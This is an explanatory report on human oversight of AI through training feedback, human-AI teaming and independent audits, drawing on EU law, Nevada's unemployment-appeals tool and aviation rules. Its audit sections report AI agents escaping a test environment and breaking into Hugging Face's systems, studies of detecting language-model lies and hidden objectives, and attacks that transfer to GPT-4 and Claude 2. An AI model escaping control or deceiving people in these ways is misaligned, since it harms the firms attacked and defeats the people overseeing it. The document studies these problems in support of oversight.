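# Audits, Human Feedback in Training and Human-AI Teams as Legally Required Oversight of AI

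## Three points at which people can oversee an AI system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that assigned people monitor an AI system and can act to reduce the harm it does. The European Union and several US states now require some form of it for systems that affect jobs, public benefits and other important interests. People can oversee a system at three points. They can judge its outputs while a developer trains it (human training guidance), share tasks with it while an organisation uses it (human-AI teaming), and examine it and its records at intervals or after something has gone wrong (human auditing).

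Here, "human oversight" covers human feedback in training, audits and human-AI teams. Statutes often use the term more narrowly. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use", as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. That covers human-AI teams but leaves out training and most audits.

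### One benefits office

Take a public office that pays unemployment benefits and uses a language model, a program that generates text, to draft decisions on claims.

Before the office bought the model, its developer paid annotators, people who write, label or compare outputs to produce training data. An annotator might read two drafts for the same sample claim and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model to predict such ratings, then trains the drafting model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. Human training guidance includes these ratings as well as worked examples and written principles. Annotators don't decide real claims, but they influence the general tendency of later drafts to the extent that their ratings carry over to claims unlike the ones they rated.

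A caseworker at the office then works with the finished model. This is human-AI teaming, a workflow in which a person and an AI system share a task and the person can change the result. The caseworker has the claimant's file and the model's draft, and can accept, amend or reject the draft. A correction affects only that claimant, and the caseworker may not know that the same mistake appears in a colleague's cases.

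Human auditing comes later, when people who did not build a system examine it, its records or its developer against stated criteria. Here the auditor checks a sample of past decisions against the benefit rules and reads the logs, which might show how long each caseworker kept a draft open. The audit depends heavily on disclosure, the information that a developer or user of AI must give to an auditor, a regulator or the public. The AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. An office that kept its logs only for that minimum would have none from January to show an auditor in December.

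| | Training guidance | Teaming | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people act | Before release, and in later rounds of training | While a claim is open | At intervals, or after a complaint or failure |
| Who acts | Annotators working for the developer | Caseworkers at the office | People who did not build the system |
| What they see | Drafts on sample claims | One claimant's file and the draft | Sampled decisions, logs, and whatever else the developer or office discloses |
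| What they can change | The model's general tendencies | That claimant's decision | Later practice, and past decisions if the office reopens them |

Suppose the model mistakes a one-off severance payment for weekly wages and so drafts denials for people who qualify. Annotators could help remove the fault before anyone loses money if the sample claims include severance pay and the annotators know the rule for it. A caseworker who knows the rule can correct the claim they are reviewing. An auditor can show what share of such claims the office wrongly denied, but probably only months after the claimants needed the money.

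People at all three points have to recognise a mistake before they can correct it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) treat the ability to detect failures as the basic condition of any oversight, and they give two reasons why a reviewer might miss one. A further review can help if the reviewer simply slipped, but in their view it does not help if reviewers lack the understanding needed to find that type of failure. For example, a second caseworker who has never learned the severance rule would not notice that it had been misapplied.

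### A real counterpart in Nevada

Nevada's employment agency has bought a similar system for appeals against benefit decisions. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that a state employee acting as referee holds a hearing, a Google tool reviews the hearing record and the relevant law and drafts a ruling, and the referee must sign off on it. When the agency tested the tool on old appeals, it sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law or failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director says these faults are now fixed. The contract required a 90 percent success rate, as judged by state workers.

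Officials said that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours for the older process, and an agency spokesperson said that human review can add ten to thirty minutes. On those figures, the tool saves no time on the simplest appeals, and the saving on the rest depends partly on how fast the referee reads. A mistake that the referee misses may be hard to undo. Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases* (2024) relayed a Nevada legal-aid lawyer's explanation that a district court cannot replace the referee's judgement on questions of fact with its own.

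The plan also included periodic review. According to Engadget, a governance committee was to meet weekly while the state tuned the model and quarterly after launch, to check for bias and hallucinations (invented statements presented as fact). This counts as auditing only if the committee's members did not build the system. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the agency's entry for a technology award, adds that referees' decisions and feedback will refine the tool, so the same referee both works with the tool and guides its training. The entry is promotional and should be read with some caution. It reports turnaround times cut by up to 75 percent, but in 2026 The Nevada Independent still put the rollout some weeks away, so the figure can hardly describe routine use.

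### Provider and deployer

EU law divides responsibility between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer, though an office that commissioned its own model and ran it under its own name would be both. Annotators usually work for the provider, caseworkers usually work for the deployer, and an auditor may need records from both.

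Article 14 would still apply to the office even though its model only drafts. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists a system as high-risk if it recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefits. A tool that only summarises medical reports, which the case handler must then review, can qualify for an exemption.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must act before each decision takes effect, while a human on the loop monitors the system and may step in. At the benefits office, a caseworker would be in the loop if every letter needed the caseworker's approval before it went out, and on the loop if letters went out at midnight unless the caseworker stopped them.

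Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial metaphor with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot yield an effective decision without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. By this test, a person whose signature is compulsory is in the loop, however routine signing has become. A person is on the loop if the process yields decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch. An older scale of automation presents the difference as just one more step between levels. At level five the computer acts if a human approves, and at level six it acts unless a human vetoes within a limited time. For Baum and Laux, the human's role changes in kind between those two levels.

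They then conclude, contrary to ordinary usage, that being in the loop does not make someone an overseer. They define an overseer as someone who is "systematically prepared for" monitoring the system and can intervene to substantially reduce the risks it creates. They concede that "substantially" is hard to define when nobody has a ground truth for what is safe enough. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on every draft may not be overseeing any of the decisions, even though each one requires that click. A trained supervisor who can halt the midnight batch may protect claimants better, even though most letters go out without the supervisor handling them.

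Baum and Laux read EU law the same way. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and a perfunctory human approval step can satisfy that wording. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which they take to mean a working way to intervene and someone ready to use it.

In a small office, the same caseworker will probably hold both roles and so must get through the caseload while also questioning the AI's output. Baum and Laux see this as a conflict of roles and suggest two ways to reduce it, though they admit that neither removes it. The office can add an independent overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions, much as an auditor does, or the designers can build the system to show when the caseworker's judgement disagrees with an independent benchmark.

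Baum and Laux also sort corrective roles by timing. Someone who can act before a decision takes effect can correct that decision, as when a caseworker checks the day's letters in a batch before they are posted. Someone who reads the logs a week later can correct only future decisions. People can also set limits in advance, such as a rule that the model may never draft a denial when papers are missing. Baum and Laux count this as corrective only if people can revise the limit in response to how the live system behaves, and they class fixed choices as design. By that standard, a single round of ratings before release is not oversight, while the continuing feedback that Nevada describes comes closer to it.

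### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. A caseworker who has read fifty sound drafts may read the fifty-first less closely, and their approval, while still required, is then a weak check. The AI Act mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, object that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Context would include the backlog, which is the deployer's responsibility.

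Critics of the Nevada tool had the same worry. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," state senator Skip Daly told The Nevada Independent. Michele Evermore, a former official at the US Department of Labor, pointed to the pressure on staff to clear a backlog by ticking a box. Both were predicting how referees would behave, without measurements of it.

### Oversight and control

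Manheim and Homewood make a different main distinction. They call all of these activities supervision and divide them into control and oversight. Control works before or during operation, at the level of engineering and day-to-day management, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance. It detects failures, leads to remedies, or gives managers a reason to prevent future failures. Oversight meant to prevent harm must work through a control. For example, when a team attacks a model before release to find its weaknesses, this prevents harm only if someone then fixes or contains them.

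In Manheim and Homewood's terms, RLHF is control exercised in advance, the caseworker's compulsory approval is control during use, and the auditor's sampling of old decisions is oversight. Officials most readily describe compulsory approval of each output as human oversight, yet Manheim and Homewood class it as control, and Baum and Laux class it as part of the decision process itself.

Some of this depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector. A manager can describe the inspector as a separate overseer of the machines, or describe the machines and inspector as one system with a person in the loop. The same goes for the caseworker. Manheim and Homewood think the choice matters because it can affect how people manage the system. Whichever description managers choose, they should state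 how the supervision is meant to work and against which risks. Saying that a human is in the loop does not show that anyone meaningfully supervises the system. They write that in some workflows the human provides only "a veneer of human oversight".

Manheim and Homewood's distinction helps to establish whether an arrangement can stop a wrongful denial or only find it afterwards, while Baum and Laux's helps to establish whether the person reviewing the draft can do more than approve it. A legislator who wants claimants to get correct decisions needs to know both.

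### Which laws call for which form

Rules on product safety and data protection focus on the period when a system is in use. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by machines. Newer US laws on automated decisions are similar. According to National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*, a California act that takes effect in July 2027 requires a human to corroborate any dismissal or disciplinary decision based primarily on a system's output, and a Colorado act that takes effect in January 2027 lets people request meaningful human review after an adverse decision. State and city laws against employment discrimination tend to require audits and disclosure, and Legal 500's *State And Local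 Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) lists Illinois and New York City among the places with such laws. None of these laws requires developers to use human ratings in training or sets a standard for annotators' work.

### Where the positions part

The first disagreement is over the factual question of whether a trained person who starts from a model's draft notices when the draft is wrong. If caseworkers catch most bad drafts, a duty to review each one protects claimants at the point when protecting them is easiest. If they catch few, the duty takes up time and reassures claimants without much reason. An opinion piece in The Nevada Independent takes the second view of the state's appeals tool and doubts that having an employee look over its drafts counts as oversight.

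Doubts about the caseworker are a reason to rely more on auditors, but their value then depends on what their access lets them find and whether they find it soon enough to help anyone. Human feedback in training could in principle prevent errors that caseworkers and auditors can only catch, if ratings on sample claims govern how the model handles claims that no annotator saw. People also disagree about how to test these forms of oversight and how to word a legal duty. An inspector can check from documents that a caseworker received training, but it is much harder to establish whether the caseworker's oversight is effective.

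Manheim and Homewood also raise the possibility that no available form of supervision is enough for some systems and risks. Where that is true, adding overseers will not help, and the office has to decide whether to use the model at all.

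## The case for a trained person working alongside the system

If the benefits office goes ahead with its drafting model, the caseworker will be the only overseer with the claimant's file open before the letter goes out, since the annotators will have finished their work by then and the auditors won't have started. This is the main argument for human-AI teaming.

A caseworker can know facts that never reached the model. Suppose a claimant mentions on the phone that the "final payment" in her bank records was severance. The model has only the records and drafts a denial, but the caseworker also knows what the claimant said. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe a common hope that people are better than AI systems at judging individual or unusual cases and at bringing ethics and social norms into a decision.

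The caseworker can also act in time to prevent harm. An auditor who finds the severance fault in December may get the claimant her back payments, but by then she may have been behind on rent since spring.

The claimant also gets a person who can explain the decision and change it. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. One insisted that somebody had to be responsible for the grade, and "we can't say it is the AI".

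These arguments concern what a caseworker could do. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on whether people actually catch errors have given mixed results. Whether a caseworker catches them depends a good deal on how the office sets up the work.

### How the work passes between person and model

The office first divides the task between the model and the caseworker. For example, the model might extract dates and payments from the file and draft a decision, while the caseworker decides the claim. The office should write this division down, because a caseworker who assumes the model has checked the payment dates probably won't check them.

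The screen then has to show the caseworker enough information to disagree with the draft. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant cues must be available, and the person must notice them and interpret them correctly. In the severance case, the useful cue is the payment that the model counted as wages, shown next to the draft. A confidence score might not help, since a model can report high confidence while misclassifying every severance payment it processes.

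The office also chooses whether the caseworker reviews every draft or only those that software picks out as doubtful. Sterz and colleagues describe one method for picking them out, conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has a single answer, the decision goes through automatically. If it has several, a person chooses among them, and on some tasks people decide more accurately when they choose only from the set. At a chosen probability of 95 percent, though, up to one set in twenty can lack the correct answer. If such a set contains only "deny", the office sends out a wrong denial that no caseworker has read.

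A caseworker who disagrees with a draft amends or discards it, and the office's software must then send the caseworker's version. The record should keep the original draft, the change, the reason and the caseworker's name, so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened. But Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may leave a bad output alone if they doubt they can justify changing it. An office could weaken that incentive by also asking caseworkers to explain a sample of their approvals.

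The caseworker can't fix every fault alone, so the last step is escalation. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who overrides an AI tool's finding for one patient and also reports the pattern to people who can retrain or suspend the tool. The caseworker can likewise correct one claim and send a note about severance pay to whoever manages the model, so that colleagues don't each have to discover the same error.

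### What makes the caseworker effective

Sterz and colleagues define an effective overseer as someone who has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They hold that an overseer must meet all four conditions and that meeting them is enough.

Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The caseworker has it if a rejected draft stays rejected. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or interventions that others in the workplace ignore by default. The caseworker's reject button would be a pseudo-option if supervisors reinstated the model's drafts whenever the backlog grew. The caseworker doesn't need power over the model itself. For a tool that assesses university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough that the person can disregard a recommendation and report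 problems to the provider.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. The caseworker needs to know the severance rule, the claimant's documents and roughly where the model tends to fail. Training that exposes people to system errors in advance can help. The model's draft can bias the caseworker's review, because someone who has just read that a claimant earned too much will more readily notice evidence of earnings. Sterz and colleagues discuss this anchoring effect and the possible remedy of withholding the system's output until the person has formed a view. At the benefits office, this would use up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

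Self-control means that the person can choose any available course of action and follow it through, which includes being able to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A tired caseworker who has reviewed a long run of sound drafts is in much the same position.

A person has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. A prejudiced caseworker could use the override to deny benefits to people they dislike. A more ordinary problem is that a caseworker with a target for closed claims can meet it fastest by approving the draft.

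Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. This limits the argument that a caseworker can answer to the claimant. By that standard, if the office withholds the necessary training, time or authority, the caseworker is not morally responsible for a wrongful denial, even if they signed the letter. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control, in which people are given responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

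Effectiveness in this sense is a matter of degree. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much is enough in a given setting, so a legislator who adopted their definition would still have to set the threshold.

### What the job is like

Self-control and fitting intentions depend heavily on the design of the job. Faas and colleagues ran workshops with four groups of three people who had experience grading in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI model's marks on 82 answers, or about fifteen seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's mark, but they found this inefficient and concluded that they could not check everything that way. Some felt frustrated, bored or useless. One participant said the layout looked like an ordinary stack of exams, which brought back the habit of grading them.

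The habit of grading an answer first and then comparing may be less foolish than the participants thought, because it is close to what Sterz and colleagues suggest as a protection against anchoring. An office that wants independent judgement may have to pay for work that feels redundant to the people doing it.

One participant enjoyed the task more by looking specifically for unduly harsh marks that would make a student fail. The groups sketched better screens on paper, sorting or filtering the answers so that users could concentrate on the important ones. Two groups left out the accept-or-reject choice for each test. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with existing research on job design to produce twelve considerations for oversight screens, including varied work, feedback on what an intervention changed, freedom over timing and method, and contact with other overseers. The researchers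 also suggest that a human-like AI colleague could make the work more sociable, but warn that it may increase bias.

These designs suit a university that accepts human checks on only a selection of tests, but they work less well for a benefits office if a caseworker must approve every letter, because the approval button then has to stay. The workshops were also small, and they recorded how people experienced the task, not how many errors a better screen would help them catch.

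### Separating the task from its oversight

Gaube and colleagues' framework has a task layer and an oversight layer around it. At the benefits office, the task layer contains the claim, the model, the caseworker and the office's procedures. The oversight layer contains the people assigned to reduce the risks of that work, any software that helps them, and the time and organisational support they have. Overseers monitor the task layer, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, then monitor again to see what their intervention changed. Because the framework describes roles, the same caseworker can be both a user of the model and an overseer.

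Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer often needs at least three parts:

- **Real-time oversight** changes or stops a single output before it does harm, as when the caseworker corrects a draft.
- **Systemic oversight** changes the system or the work around it. A designer might notice that denials have risen among claimants with severance pay and retrain the model.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer might use claimants' complaints to order that retraining.

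Systemic and compliance oversight come close to auditing when the people responsible did not build the system. The caseworker mainly does real-time oversight, for which the office can set more or less demanding aims. The least demanding is handover, where the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder, because the person must notice a bad draft that may look like any other. The most demanding is synergy, where the person and the system do better together than either would alone.

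A caseworker can be fairly good at detecting errors and still fall short of synergy. Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 claims right. If the caseworker corrects 40 of the 100 bad drafts but spoils 50 of the good ones, the office ends up with 890 correct decisions, ten fewer than if it had sent the drafts out unread. Synergy therefore also requires the caseworker to leave good drafts alone.

### How the EU's aviation regulator defines teaming

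EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has tried to define human-AI teaming. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts AI systems by how much authority they have over decisions and actions.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Supplies information or supports a choice | Takes every decision and carries out every action |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out tasks under a division fixed in advance | Directs the system, can override it at any time and remains accountable |
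| 2B: collaboration | Works towards a shared goal under a division that can change in real time | Same powers as at 2A, with continuous communication |
| 3A: advanced automation | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely and acts as a safeguard |
| 3B: advanced automation | Decides and acts unsupervised | Takes no part |

EASA counts work with an AI system as teaming only from Level 2. By that standard, a caseworker who decides each claim with the help of a draft is only receiving assistance. An office that posts its letters at midnight unless someone stops them is closer to Level 2, or even Level 3A if the person only watches from a distance.

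EASA uses the example of a descending aircraft to illustrate collaboration. The system manages speed with the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim and leaves the throttle alone. Either can perform a given task, but not both at once. A developer seeking approval should document who the users are, what expertise they need, who does which tasks, and what happens when the system performs badly. A benefits office could usefully document the same things for its drafting model.

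The levels are still guidance, and the rules built on them are only proposals. In November 2025 EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice covers assistance and teaming, and the public had three months to comment. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. A paper that EASA (2026) submitted to a conference in September describes the first notice and does not mention the publication of a second. In June EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which explores the greater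 autonomy of Level 3, and accepted comments until 12 August.

Pilots have objected to Level 2 itself. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association argues that people must remain the sole decision-makers and cautions against rules that could give AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. EASA's concept paper would let a person hand over some authority to the system at Level 2 and take it back at any time. That amounts to keeping authority only if a pilot would notice the need to intervene and have time to do so.

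EASA relies on other safeguards as well as the override. The concept paper initially excludes machine learning from the components with the highest safety-assurance levels, whether or not a pilot can intervene. The agency told Halldale that its proposal also bars safety-related systems from learning while in operation. Its September paper adds that putting a human in the loop "is not enough" unless that person has a clear and workable role, including training, alerts and a means of recovery.

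### A teammate as an independent check

A person who shares the work may be a poor check on it. Collaboration in EASA's sense requires the person and the system to share an understanding of the situation, so the person may also share the system's mistake. The person's roles can conflict too, as Baum and Laux see in a caseworker who has to both clear claims and question drafts. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who has to invite the best candidates and also oversee the AI tool for unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who appear less suitable.

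Different people can take the two roles. In a talk summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg noted that overseers under the AI Act can be employees who use the system or third parties. Gaube and colleagues give a hospital example in which front-line radiologists use an AI tool and a senior radiologist audits their decisions. At the benefits office, caseworkers could contribute what they know about the claimant, and a senior colleague with no target for closed claims could review a sample of their decisions.

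Separating the roles has drawbacks. The senior colleague hasn't spoken to the claimant and can stop only the wrongful denials in the sample. It can also become unclear who is responsible. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the job to the other, and concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions.

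The second person must also be independent in practice. A reviewer who starts from the model's draft and a colleague's approval has two reasons to agree before reading the file. Under EASA's September paper, an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may be exempt from formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on the outputs without such verification, the tool should qualify at a level that matches the risk. A benefits office that wanted its staff to verify outputs to the same standard would need someone to work through each claim without seeing the draft, which would take about as much time as deciding the claims without the model.

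## The case for independent audits with compulsory disclosure

An auditor can reassess a sample of closed claims without looking at the model's drafts. A large enough sample reveals faults that no caseworker could see in a single file.

Discrimination is the clearest example. Suppose the office denies 12 percent of men's claims and 18 percent of women's. Each denial may look reasonable to the caseworker who signed it. Even a caseworker who tallied 50 claims from each group would learn little, because chance alone typically moves the difference between two samples of that size by about seven percentage points. With 2,000 claims from each group, chance moves it by about one point. Only someone who compares many cases can detect the gap, and the auditor must then find out whether differences between the claims justify it.

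The auditor should also be independent of the firms that built and use the model. In a keynote reported on Freedom to Tinker, a technology-policy blog, Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence objected that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers may not foresee every risk, and that commercial pressure may push safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a release early. The proposal, led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, cites pre-release tests in which British and American government institutes found problems that developers then fixed.

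Publication lets people outside the firm act on the findings. Thirty benefits offices that use the same model could rely on one audit of its developer, but few of them could test the model properly themselves. Brundage and colleagues add that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. Without published findings, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one and spend less.

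Firms sometimes arrange their own inspections. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded the inspection association that became the first TÜV, a testing body. But the least careful firms can stay out of a voluntary scheme. Brundage and colleagues warn that responsible developers would then bear the cost of audits while the public remained exposed to the industry's weakest members.

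### Compliance audits, model evaluations and incident investigations

A compliance audit checks whether a firm did what it promised or what a rule required. At the benefits office, an auditor might check training records to see whether every caseworker learned the severance rule, as promised. A firm that promised little can pass such an audit even if its model is bad.

A model evaluation examines what the model does. For example, the evaluator might give it 500 invented claims that include severance pay and count the wrongful denials. A good result wouldn't show that caseworkers use the model properly, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify what a developer claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards.

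An incident investigation starts from a known harm and works back to its causes. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. Investigators with a legal right to the evidence could have pursued new questions that came up during the investigation.

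### From scope to follow-up

The auditor first decides what to examine. If the auditor tests the provider's standard model but the office runs a version with extra instructions and its own document search, even an accurate result may reveal little about the letters claimants receive. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone treats one component as if it represented the whole. They want auditors to consider the entire company, since a developer usually runs many models and the most visible one may also have the fewest problems.

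The auditor then sets the criteria, preferably before seeing any results, so that nobody can move the pass mark afterwards. This is fairly easy at the benefits office, where the law on severance pay determines which decisions are correct. It is harder for general-purpose models, for which Brundage and colleagues find no accepted set of criteria detailed enough. They note that existing rules mostly require developers to have safety policies without specifying much of their content, so an auditor may end up holding a developer to the developer's own standards.

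Next the auditor gathers evidence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists documentation, traceable data and access to logs among the conditions for outside scrutiny. The auditor should choose which claims to sample, because the office could otherwise select its strongest ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend that, as in finance, the auditor draw an adverse inference if the office withholds a record without adequate justification.

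The tests might include reworking 200 old claims without the drafts and submitting pairs of invented claims that differ only in the claimant's sex. The auditor can also repeat some of the provider's tests to check whether it reported only favourable results. The provider must not train the model on the auditor's test claims, or the model could pass because they were in its training data. Auditors can plant distinctive "canary" text in the claims to help detect such training later.

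Before finalizing the findings, the auditor lets the office correct factual errors and records any objections that remain. The report should then state the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the recommendations, and anything the auditor could not examine.

During follow-up, someone checks that the office fixed the fault and dealt with the claims it had wrongly denied. Findings also go out of date when the provider updates the model. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the model version and settings it covers, and to expire or drop a level when these change materially. They suggest annual or half-yearly reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of behaviour that can change within days.

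### What each kind of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a system will miss too much. It distinguishes access to the model from "outside-the-box" access, which is access to information about how people built and used the model.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it helps establish | What it leaves open |
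|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Failures on tested inputs, and gaps between groups | Whether other inputs cause failures, and why |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Weaknesses that better-targeted tests expose | Much of the internal cause |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and further training | Hidden weaknesses, dormant abilities and some internal causes | How the firm built and uses the model |
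| Documents and training data | Design records, code, datasets and internal test results | Where a fault came from, and whether the firm knew | How the model behaves on new inputs |
| Logs and staff | Records of use, and interviews | What happened, and whether practice matched policy | Events that nobody recorded or will describe |

A black-box test can reveal faults but cannot rule them out, because nobody can try every possible input. An auditor who sends the benefits model 10,000 claims may never include the combination of payments that causes an error. The auditor also cannot tell whether the model avoided a mistake or a separate filter caught it. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't solve the problem, since Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations tend not to match their reasoning.

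White-box access includes the weights (numbers that the model learned in training), the activations (values it computes while processing an input) and the gradients (measures of how small changes would affect a result). With gradients, an auditor can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input push the model towards failure. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model, whose internals they could see, and then transferring them. An auditor who can train the model further can also look for abilities that its developer suppressed, because training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo some safety measures.

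White-box access can also provide evidence that a model lacks a fault. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. Sample conversations can show only that the model didn't pander in those conversations. If an auditor finds no trace of the user's politics in the values the model computes internally, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to those politics. The tools for reading such values are still imperfect.

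Documents and data help an auditor find where a fault came from. In the severance case, the training records might show that annotators had approved drafts that counted severance pay as wages. The provider could then correct the ratings and retrain the model, and the auditor could look for other mistakes by the same annotators. Staff interviews can reveal whether caseworkers had time to read the drafts.

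Not everyone demands the same level of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. This access gives direct evidence of the actual system's behavior and carries less risk than deeper access, so whether auditors need more depends on the context.

Goyal and colleagues tested that question in three simulated audits. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied each probe's depth of access to a model, number of queries and size. In the first audit, the probes estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With moderately large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

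Access mattered more when the developer might be cheating. The second audit tested whether probes could detect a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Probes given only the final yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Access to the model's internals raised the average to about 0.7.

The third audit tested whether probes could detect lies by four large language models. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internals, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. With both the larger sample and the internal layer, they reached 0.98. Even with full access, however, they averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from their training data.

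The models in the first two audits were tiny, and other auditing methods might do better with the same resources, so the exact figures may not carry over to a benefits model. The reason for the fairness result probably does carry over, because a gap between groups is a difference in average outputs, which an auditor can measure without seeing inside the model. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore ask for thousands of decisions before asking for the weights, but one who suspects the provider of faking responses needs to see inside the model. In an experiment where teams searched a model for a hidden objective, the team with deeper access also did better.

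Auditors can do little with access to a model unless they also have information about it and enough time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat access, information and time separately because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They suggest black-box access and minimal information for minor updates, grey-box access and substantial information for models with significant jumps in capability, and white-box access and comprehensive information when a release decision depends on the result.

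Practice can fall well short of this. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the non-profit SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but received only four. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, says that at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that legal mandates would be needed to change this.

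### Disclosure to the auditor, the regulator and the public

An auditor needs the most detailed information because they must test the firm's claims against raw records. But if the benefits office discloses its logs only to an auditor, the office can ignore the findings, and a confidentiality agreement may stop the auditor from telling anyone. The auditor may also need information from the provider that the office can't supply. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems built from several components, found that nearly 75 percent took an internal approach, constrained by access to datasets, model parameters or ways to remedy faults.

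A regulator with suitable powers could respond to the findings by ordering the office to reopen severance claims, asking other offices whether they use the same model, and checking whether the auditor did the work properly. To do this, it needs the full report and sometimes the evidence behind it.

The public needs to know the fault, the dates and the model version more than it needs the weights. With those facts, a claimant denied in March can tell whether to challenge the decision, and another office can check its own decisions. Researchers also need to know the auditor's access and methods. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without them, since a finding of no problems means much less after a few days of queries than after months inside the firm.

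Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. They don't think public disclosure can replace auditors, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

### Four levels of assurance

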